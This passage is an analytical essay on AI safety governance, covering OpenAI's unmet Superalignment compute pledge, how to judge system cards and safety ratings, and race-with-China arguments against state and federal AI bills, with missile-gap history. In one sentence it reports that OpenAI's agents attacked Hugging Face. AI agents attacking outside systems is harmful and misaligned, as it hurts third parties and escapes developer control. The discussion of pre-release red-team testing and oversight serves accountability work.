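In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The team needed computing power for its experiments, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Senior staff had repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. The six were anonymous, but Leike had complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman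 in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's criticism by thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but it doesn't explain what happened to the computing power. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's wider research. Within weeks, Altman was leading a new Safety and Security Committee, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). A committee can review decisions, but researchers would still need chips to do the safety work.

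The promise was also hard to check. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023. The team might have expected any of these amounts in its first year:

| Reading of the promise | First year |
|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 200 units |
| 5% a year for four years | 50 units |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 10 to 20 units |

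A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of the same total, OpenAI fell far short on the first two readings. On the third, it wasn't yet behind when it disbanded the team. The wording let OpenAI get credit in 2023 for computing power it might not have to provide until 2027.

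The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. A company could let outsiders check such a promise by stating a number of chip-hours for each quarter and naming someone independent to count them. Keeping the promise would show only that the company had paid for research, which might still fail.

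A lack of complaints from former OpenAI staff wouldn't have been much reassurance. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing their shares. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But an employee deciding whether to speak couldn't have been sure that OpenAI wouldn't enforce it.

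### How to read a system card

Some system cards arrive late or never, but a card that does appear can still leave out what a reader most needs. These questions help:

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the testers use? | The released version, or an earlier one with a list of later changes | Only the model's name |
| How long did they have? | Dates and hours of work | "Extensive testing" |
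| Who were they? | Named testers, with any financial ties to the developer | "External experts" |
| What access did they have? | The model with and without safeguards, and freedom to publish | The same access as a customer |
| What result would have stopped the release? | A threshold that the developer set beforehand | "Unacceptable risk" |
| Has such a result ever stopped a release? | A named model and a date | No example |

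Testers need access to the model without its safeguards, because testing only the protected version shows whether the safeguards hold, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Testers also have to try hard to bring out dangerous abilities. If a model fails at hacking because they gave it poor tools, they learn little about what a skilled attacker could do with it. For abilities related to weapons, the most informative test is often an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it.

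Developers can avoid the question about stopping a release more easily than the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at xAI. A draft of the company's safety framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but someone who read only the final framework wouldn't know that the model had exceeded them.

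If a developer's tests have never delayed a model, its models may all have been safe, or the test results may not be able to change its plans. OpenAI and Anthropic can each cite such a delay, since OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is a good document to practice on because the company's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research was close and increasingly subjective.

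The name "Claude Opus 4.6" doesn't identify which version was tested, because a developer can test several versions of a model during training, so the reader should match each result to a version. Limited testing time is probably not the main weakness of this finding, since more weeks of the same tests may not settle a judgement that has become subjective. Anthropic made the judgement itself. Its staff can have better access than any outsider, but the company had a strong interest in the answer, because a different one might have obliged it to pause.

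The card has a fairly good answer to the question of what could have stopped the release, because the pledge to pause was still in force, although Anthropic had to judge the threshold for itself. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its doubts, which a company interested only in reassuring people would have left out. The conclusion would be more convincing if an outside reviewer with nothing to lose from a pause had examined the same evidence and agreed.

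### Outside ratings of developers

Few people have time to read every system card and safety framework, so journalists and legislators often rely on ratings. Two of the most detailed come from the non-profits Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, and SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management and employed Stelling and her colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do and say across six areas, while SaferAI scores only what they promise in their safety frameworks.

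| | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Seven experts grade companies using 37 indicators, with no fixed weights | Researchers score frameworks on 65 weighted criteria |
| Companies | 9 | 12 |
| Date of results | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Highest | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24% |
| Lowest | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all F | Cohere 8% |

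SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so an observer should look up the newer scores before quoting these. The December study assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a C in the 2026 edition, but its score only went from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the grade boundary at 2.3. The 2026 edition had one new reviewer and two new indicators, which could easily account for a difference that small. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to explain that way.

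The overall grade is an average of the six areas, so a company can offset a weak plan by publicizing it well. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds people. The D+ is the relevant grade for a legislator worried about losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and most of that year's training pauses.

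Some indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute's survey or for endorsing a political call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral, which came last and hadn't answered the survey, told AFP that the index doesn't suit the way the company develops open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, because a developer loses much of its control once people can download a model. But a company can publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers whatever kind of model it makes.

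SaferAI publishes its reasons for each score, so readers can check them against the framework. The main weakness of the scores is that a company can do well for good promises that it then breaks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Grok 4, which xAI released without a system card despite promising to share test results. The scores also reflect whether a framework contains a safeguard, not how well it would work, so a threshold set far too high can still earn points. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

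The two ratings sometimes disagree because they measure different things. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit, while the institute, which considers a wider range of evidence, places Google DeepMind well ahead. Agreement between the ratings is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks.

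Neither organisation certifies that a particular model is safe to use. Safety ratings of individual models are more relevant to that question. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a set of ratings published in December 2026, in which models differed widely in how they behaved as agents and open-weight models did worst.

Anthropic can truthfully advertise first place in both ratings, but its 34% from SaferAI is still a low score. SaferAI chose a demanding standard, based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. It also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%, if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. When a developer says that competition makes a stricter commitment impossible, an observer can check whether a competitor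 has already made that commitment.

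## Claims of urgency in lawmaking, and who gains from them

Lawmakers usually hear claims of urgency from people who want a law passed or stopped. Two questions help in judging them:

- Would the rule in dispute slow frontier development at all?
- Does the speaker act on the claim when that costs them something?

A rule that only requires companies to publish a safety plan can't give China the lead, however close China is. A politician who says America must beat China, but lets American companies sell China the chips it needs to catch up, either doesn't believe the claim or means a different kind of race.

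### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, grouping passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses kept expressing three beliefs, and senators repeated them: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and the American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

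Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, asked senators to weigh national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, chief executive of Deep Media, warned them not to copy China's regulations. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush.

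Gupta and Coons were talking about values, which don't affect how long a safety measure takes. Dally mentioned a lead, but in that remark he didn't name a measure that would endanger it. So although the passages Leach quotes are full of race framing, none of them is a complete claim of urgency.

Leach points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Both could be true if worldwide progress is unstoppable but one country's lead is easy to lose. In that case, the argument against strict rules is about the lead, and it needs an estimate of how many months the rules would take off that lead.

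Leach doesn't count how often each belief came up, and senators may have held these views before any executive testified. She also writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but she lists 21 witnesses. She classes eight of them as tech industry and five more as partly or formerly in the industry. One of the five is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

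### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before release, write a safety plan, have a way to shut a model down and undergo a yearly outside audit. In August OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The company argued that Congress should make such rules instead, because they affected national security and America's competitive position.

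Transformer reports that another opponent, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

SB 1047 could have delayed the release of a frontier model until its developer finished the required tests. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already committed the company to testing for catastrophic risks, so the law would have delayed OpenAI further only where it required more than the company had promised. Legislators needed an estimate of that additional delay. A company couldn't have avoided the bill by moving out of California, because the bill covered companies that did business in the state wherever they were based.

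Anthropic faced the same rivals but told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Competition with China therefore can't by itself explain OpenAI's opposition. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

The most reasonable part of OpenAI's letter was its preference for a federal law. An observer could test that preference against what OpenAI then asked the federal government for.

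### What OpenAI and Google asked for in March 2025

In early 2025, the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI had told California to leave the rules to Congress, but it now asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws without binding federal rules to replace them. It proposed that companies cooperate with the federal government voluntarily instead.

Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, get more AI into government offices and loosen copyright limits on training data. Some of these requests do affect how fast a developer can move. For example, a company that can't train on books and newspapers might end up with a worse model. But copyright law and building permits aren't safety measures. Only the request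 about state laws had much to do with safety, and to support it OpenAI needed to show which state laws would slow it down, and by how much.

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman was already using the argument in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

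In its submission, Google also asked for federal law to override state AI laws, and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. It also argued that export controls overburdened American cloud companies. Google therefore cited competition as a reason to loosen both the rules on itself and some of the export controls that restrained China.

### Blocking state laws

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, agreed that the United States should win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes both, along with Sam Altman's request for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Cruz and the White House then backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race that year, and its chief executive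 said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, told NPR (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026) that the prospect of ten years without enforcement had been "really, genuinely scary".

State AI laws cover many things besides frontier models. For example, Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, sponsored a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm. A company can add that safeguard to a product while its researchers keep training the next model. The race can't justify a moratorium that covers such laws, because most of what the moratorium would block has no effect on the race.

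The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger. Fifty states could define a "safety incident" in fifty ways, and a developer would need lawyers to keep track of them. But if the states only require documents, the developer can usually write one plan that satisfies the strictest state and send it to all the others, which adds work for its lawyers but very little for its engineers. A patchwork would cause serious delays if several states each had to approve a model before release, and an opponent of state laws could point to any bill that requires this.

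In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which again justified limits on state laws by the need to win a race against America's adversaries. Its main threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), was that the Commerce Department would withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the order, as did some of Trump's supporters. The order required nothing of developers, so it removed whatever delay state laws caused without providing another safeguard.

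### The White House memo on Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google employee, proposed a bill on AI transparency early in 2026. It passed a House committee unanimously. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo mentions neither China nor competition.

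So the White House memo isn't a claim of urgency. Utah politicians came closer to making one. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Republican leaders feared that laws on how companies develop AI could drive those companies out of the country. The speaker of Utah's House, Mike Schultz, said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state writing laws that touched on national security.

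HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, a child protection plan. These developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia told the committee that the bill did not interfere with development. None of its main duties would have made a developer wait before training or releasing a model, though writing the plans would have taken some staff time.

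Mintz's *White House Opposes Utah AI Transparency Bill Amid Broader Federal Preemption Push* (2026) notes that Trump's executive order had hinted at an exemption for state laws on child safety, one of the bill's two main subjects. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it couldn't protect children, but didn't comment on the memo. The administration may have had a good reason for opposing the bill, such as wanting a single federal reporting system. But its officials had urged Fiefia several times to drop the bill, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, and the memo gave no reason that a legislator could address with an amendment. The bill never got a floor vote.

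### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law in June 2026. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that one of its supporters, the Republican Erin Houchin, said America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. They closely resemble the rules the White House had called unfixable in Utah.

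| | Utah's HB 286 | FRONTIER Act and the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) | The same threshold |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those earning at least $500 million a year | Those earning more than $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Must be public | Must be public |
| Safety incidents | Developers report them to a state office | Developers report them |
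| Rules protecting minors | Child protection plan | States keep their own rules |

The June draft also required licensed independent auditors to check large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. A developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He evidently doesn't think public safety plans and outside audits would make the country lose that lead. A supporter of this bill can still oppose HB 286 by arguing that regulation should be left to Congress, but can't easily claim that such duties help China.

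The dispute then moved to state laws. In the July version, Section 9(b) would stop states from setting their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal law would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. More than 200 state lawmakers, Fiefia among them, from 42 states had already signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze on state laws about AI development.

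In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan began to rework the bill. Her version would override only those state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to submit to audits of it. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

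The new version is less simple than a single standard, so Houchin's complaint about fifty state laws would partly apply again. It would affect the pace of development only if a state used its freedom to require something slow. The audits of self-improvement could matter more because they concern work inside the laboratory. Whether they would slow that work depends on whether the developer has to stop and wait for the auditor, which is worth asking before anyone cites competition with China as an objection.

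### Who promotes the idea of a race

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the race argument from 2017 onwards through advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and submissions to government, and examines what each speaker wanted. One of the four wrote Transformer's article, which draws heavily on the paper. Because the paper relies on examples, it can show that companies used the argument but not what share of all such talk came from them.

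Many of the people claiming urgency stood to gain directly. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI, and Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Palantir's Alex Karp said that either America or its adversaries would own AI, and Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period. In 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said there was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

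Officials and companies have used the idea of an AI race with China to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, and Anthropic agreed. Under Trump, officials and Nvidia have cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible. A legislator who accepts that there is a race still doesn't know which of these policies would help to win it.

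The idea of a US-China AI race came partly from outside the companies. It took off after China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more emphasis on governments and policy commentators as its source. Companies can still profit from a fear that officials already have. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it earns them government patronage.

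### The case for Trump's refusal to slow down

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump opposed it. The best defence of his position is that a president can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. If he slowed American companies first, he would give up something he could trade for a Chinese promise. Chinese advisers have said that development comes first. He also has to answer to voters for jobs and military strength as well as safety.

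This is a good argument against a long slowdown by America alone, but not against a duty to publish a safety plan, which doesn't slow anyone down. Trump seems to accept part of this distinction, since in the same month he signed the White House Accord on internal controls and outside auditors, though the accord is voluntary.

His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had used safety itself as a reason to race. In the spring he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He has a point, because the country whose models everyone uses can decide which safeguards come with them. But that country still needs a standard to set, so anyone who agrees with Bessent has a reason to want careful American tests. Around the time of his post, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official AI talks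 led by Bessent, so he may have been less opposed to cooperation than the post suggests.

In November Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both supported adding limits on chip sales to the yearly defence bill. Nvidia and AMD would lose a large market under those limits. Johnson's support fits the belief that America's lead over China matters more than some companies' profits, although he wouldn't bear the loss himself.

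### Chip sales to China

Chip sales are a good test of whether politicians act on claims of urgency, because computing power affects America's AI lead over China far more than most safety rules do. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

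For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Those were probably faster than H200s, and the Chinese buyers wouldn't have pooled theirs, so the approved sales wouldn't have been enough to train eight models like Astra. They were still large enough to affect the lead over China much more than a ten-week test would. An administration that approved them can't convincingly argue that a safety plan from Utah puts that lead at too much risk.

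None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Although the administration approved these sales, its Commerce Department moved in November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres.

It also has a theory that makes the sales consistent. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, the US is better off if Chinese companies depend on American chips than if they learn to make their own. Alexander rejects that reasoning, but someone can sincerely believe it.

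If Sacks is right, however, the race is for customers and will last for years. Foreign governments and companies choose technology partly because they trust it, so a few weeks of testing could even help American sales. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that artificial general intelligence is imminent "a distraction". Someone who agrees with him can't also argue that a few weeks now will decide everything. It is hard for officials to defend both the chip sales and the claim of extreme urgency.

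The same test works for companies. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, which is also how Nvidia makes its money, so an observer can learn little from its consistency. Meta funds the American Edge Project's warnings about China, but it has also published open-weight models that any Chinese company can download. A company that believed a few weeks' lead was vital to national survival would be unlikely to give its models away, though Meta can reply that doing so spreads American technology, as Sacks wants.

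### The charge that caution is self-interested

Critics say the leading developers also gain from what they ask for. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has raised the possibility that they want caution to protect their market. In China, commentators and the Foreign Ministry have portrayed American proposals to slow down as a way to hold China back.

Safety rules can protect large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose the audits in the June draft cost a developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 2% for one with $500 million. But the draft required audits only for companies with revenue above $500 million, so a small start-up would pay nothing. The burden would be heaviest, relative to revenue, for mid-sized challengers just above that threshold. In 2023 Altman asked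 senators for this kind of exemption for small firms and researchers. Leach is suspicious of the request because big companies often buy start-ups or hire away their founders, but an exemption would help a start-up whatever Altman's reasons.

An observer can therefore check whom a developer's preferred rule would burden. A developer is probably protecting its position if it wants a licence that only five companies could afford. If it supports audits of itself and an exemption for newcomers, it is accepting requirements that new competitors would avoid.

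The Chinese charge is partly true by Amodei's own account. He wants democracies to keep their lead, with tighter chip controls alongside a slower pace. These controls would hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers a great deal and Anthropic very little, so his support for them is weak evidence that he believes his own warnings about danger. Anthropic's decisions to hold back Mythos and delay a training run are better evidence, because Anthropic itself lost time. A Chinese negotiator who suspected a trap could ask for terms that also bind America, such as equal inspections of American laboratories.

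### What a motive does to a claim

A company's motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false, but people often argue as if it did. They say there is no danger because the company warning of it wants to keep out competitors, or that China is no threat because the company warning about it wants a defence contract.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer would warn her 90% of the time if the danger were real, and just as often if it weren't, because warnings help it win regulation it likes. The warning then gives her no evidence either way, so her estimate should stay at 50%. She should lower it only if the developer were more likely to give the warning when it was false, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't usually have that effect.

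She then has to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Chinese models trailed American ones by several months in government tests. Both are true whether or not talk of danger helps Anthropic or the test result helped Nvidia or Palantir.

The same goes for the people who expose these motives. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, was formerly called Open Philanthropy. Under that name, it funded some of the research centres that shaped Biden's chip controls. Coefficient Giving also has close links with Anthropic. A reader might therefore check the article's quotations more carefully, but the contracts and advertisements it describes are on the public record.

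A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that selling chips to China is dangerous. If Nvidia would say so 30% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it wasn't, hearing Nvidia say it should raise the legislator's estimate to about 86%. Fiefia seemed to be speaking against his interest when he stood by HB 286 after the White House, held by his own party, told him to drop it. But in June he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote, so defying the White House may have hurt him less than it appeared to.

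## Three earlier cases of claimed urgency whose records are open

Most claims of urgency about AI are too recent for anyone to know whether they were true. Older claims from other fields are a better test of the checks, because investigators and governments have since published much of what people knew at the time. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in missiles. In the 2010s, Boeing hurried to match a new Airbus, and in 2020 drug companies tried to produce a Covid-19 vaccine in under a year.

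### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first few were ready for use, and 500 within two or three years. Americans called the expected Soviet advantage the "missile gap".

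The table shows a later forecast, from February 1960, of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (2011), gives both this forecast and the actual numbers that analysts worked out later in the 1960s.

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
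| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Satellites settled the question. The first successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by the U-2 spy plane. In September 1961 the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was right. According to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, the gap had been in America's favour since 1961, and probably since 1959.

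#### Who gained from the high estimates

In a chapter reprinted in the collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes who benefited. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which would bring the Air Force a bigger share of the defence budget than the Army and Navy. A large Soviet force would also help Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, and Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who was preparing to run for president and accused the Eisenhower administration of neglecting the danger.

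In August 1958 Symington brought Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive, to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. The CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Lanphier said that Convair tested a missile at least 20 times before considering it ready, so a country about to have 100 missiles must have carried out far more than six tests, and the CIA must have missed some. Dulles had a committee look for the missing tests, and it found none. Lanphier's reasoning was good, but it equally supported the conclusion that there had been only six tests and the forecast of 100 missiles was wrong.

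The Army and Navy also had a motive, because a small Soviet force would leave more money for them. They gave the lowest forecasts, and officials discounted these partly because of that motive. But their forecasts were the most accurate, and dismissing every estimate from an interested party would have meant rejecting them. In June 1961, when the Soviet Union had four launchers, the Army and Navy estimated "a few" and the Air Force estimated at least 120.

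#### Why honest analysts also erred

Most CIA analysts had nothing to gain from a missile gap, but they overestimated Soviet missile numbers too. Part of the error came from the Air Force's mid-1950s prediction that the Soviet Union would soon have about 500 long-range bombers. When the bombers didn't appear, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

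Soviet statements also misled the analysts. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper presented this as fact. Khrushchev gained prestige from the announcement whether or not it was true. Rivals themselves can also exaggerate their progress.

The analysts' most understandable mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it kept testing. The missile worked well, and Soviet engineers later used it to launch spacecraft. But it was enormous, and its fuel had to stay so cold that crews couldn't store it in the missile for long. The American analysts correctly judged what the Soviet Union could build, but they didn't know that its leaders had decided to build very few of these missiles and wait for a smaller model.

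#### When finding nothing is evidence

By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. The Air Force replied that spy planes hadn't photographed most of the country. In August the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* said there was too little direct evidence to establish the size of the Soviet programme, and relied partly on general ideas about Soviet strategy. Its forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers. The Army objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

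A simple calculation supports the Army. If photographs cover a share c of the likely areas, and k launch sites are scattered at random, the chance of photographing none of them is

(1 − c)^k.

Suppose the photographs cover 20% of the likely areas. A large programme of 160 launchers, eight to a site, would have 20 sites, and the chance of missing them all would be 0.8^20, or about 1%. The chance of missing a small programme with two sites would be 64%. An analyst who had been 90% sure of the large programme should be only about 14% sure after finding nothing.

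These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that analysts would recognise any site they saw. It also fails if the Soviet Union put its sites where the planes didn't fly. But even patchy coverage can be strong evidence against a large programme, because it is hard to photograph many areas without seeing some sign of one. A CIA analyst estimated that the forecast force would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers.

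#### What an outsider could have known

A newspaper reader in 1959 couldn't have made that calculation. Even senators didn't know about the U-2 flights or how much the intelligence agencies disagreed, and they mostly heard the Air Force's figures. So did analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. As a precaution, they checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles, but they didn't know that some agencies were forecasting 50. Such a check works only if the range includes the dissenters' estimates.

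President Eisenhower knew more. In 1958 he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the missing bombers, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. In his *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union*, Eisenhower (1961) said that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap looked the same. He was right, but he was defending his own record and couldn't reveal his evidence, so the public had little reason to take his word over Symington's.

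The best way for a senator to check the forecasts was to see whether their dates kept moving back. The forecast of 500 missiles was originally for 1961 or 1962. By February 1959, the CIA (1959) had recorded a six-month delay because Soviet tests were slower than expected. A year later, the main forecast for mid-1963 was still below 500 launchers. A danger that is always two or three years away may still arrive, but each postponement should make listeners less confident in the forecasting method.

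Independent review helped only partly. In August 1959 a panel of scientists, officers and defence company employees saw the secret evidence. They had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then and learned of 25, so they concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. But they shared the assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing, and still thought it might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

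### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing answered with the 737 MAX, the twelfth model derived from the original 737. Updating an old design was faster than developing a new one. It could also save airlines the cost of training their pilots in a flight simulator, if the MAX flew enough like the previous model.

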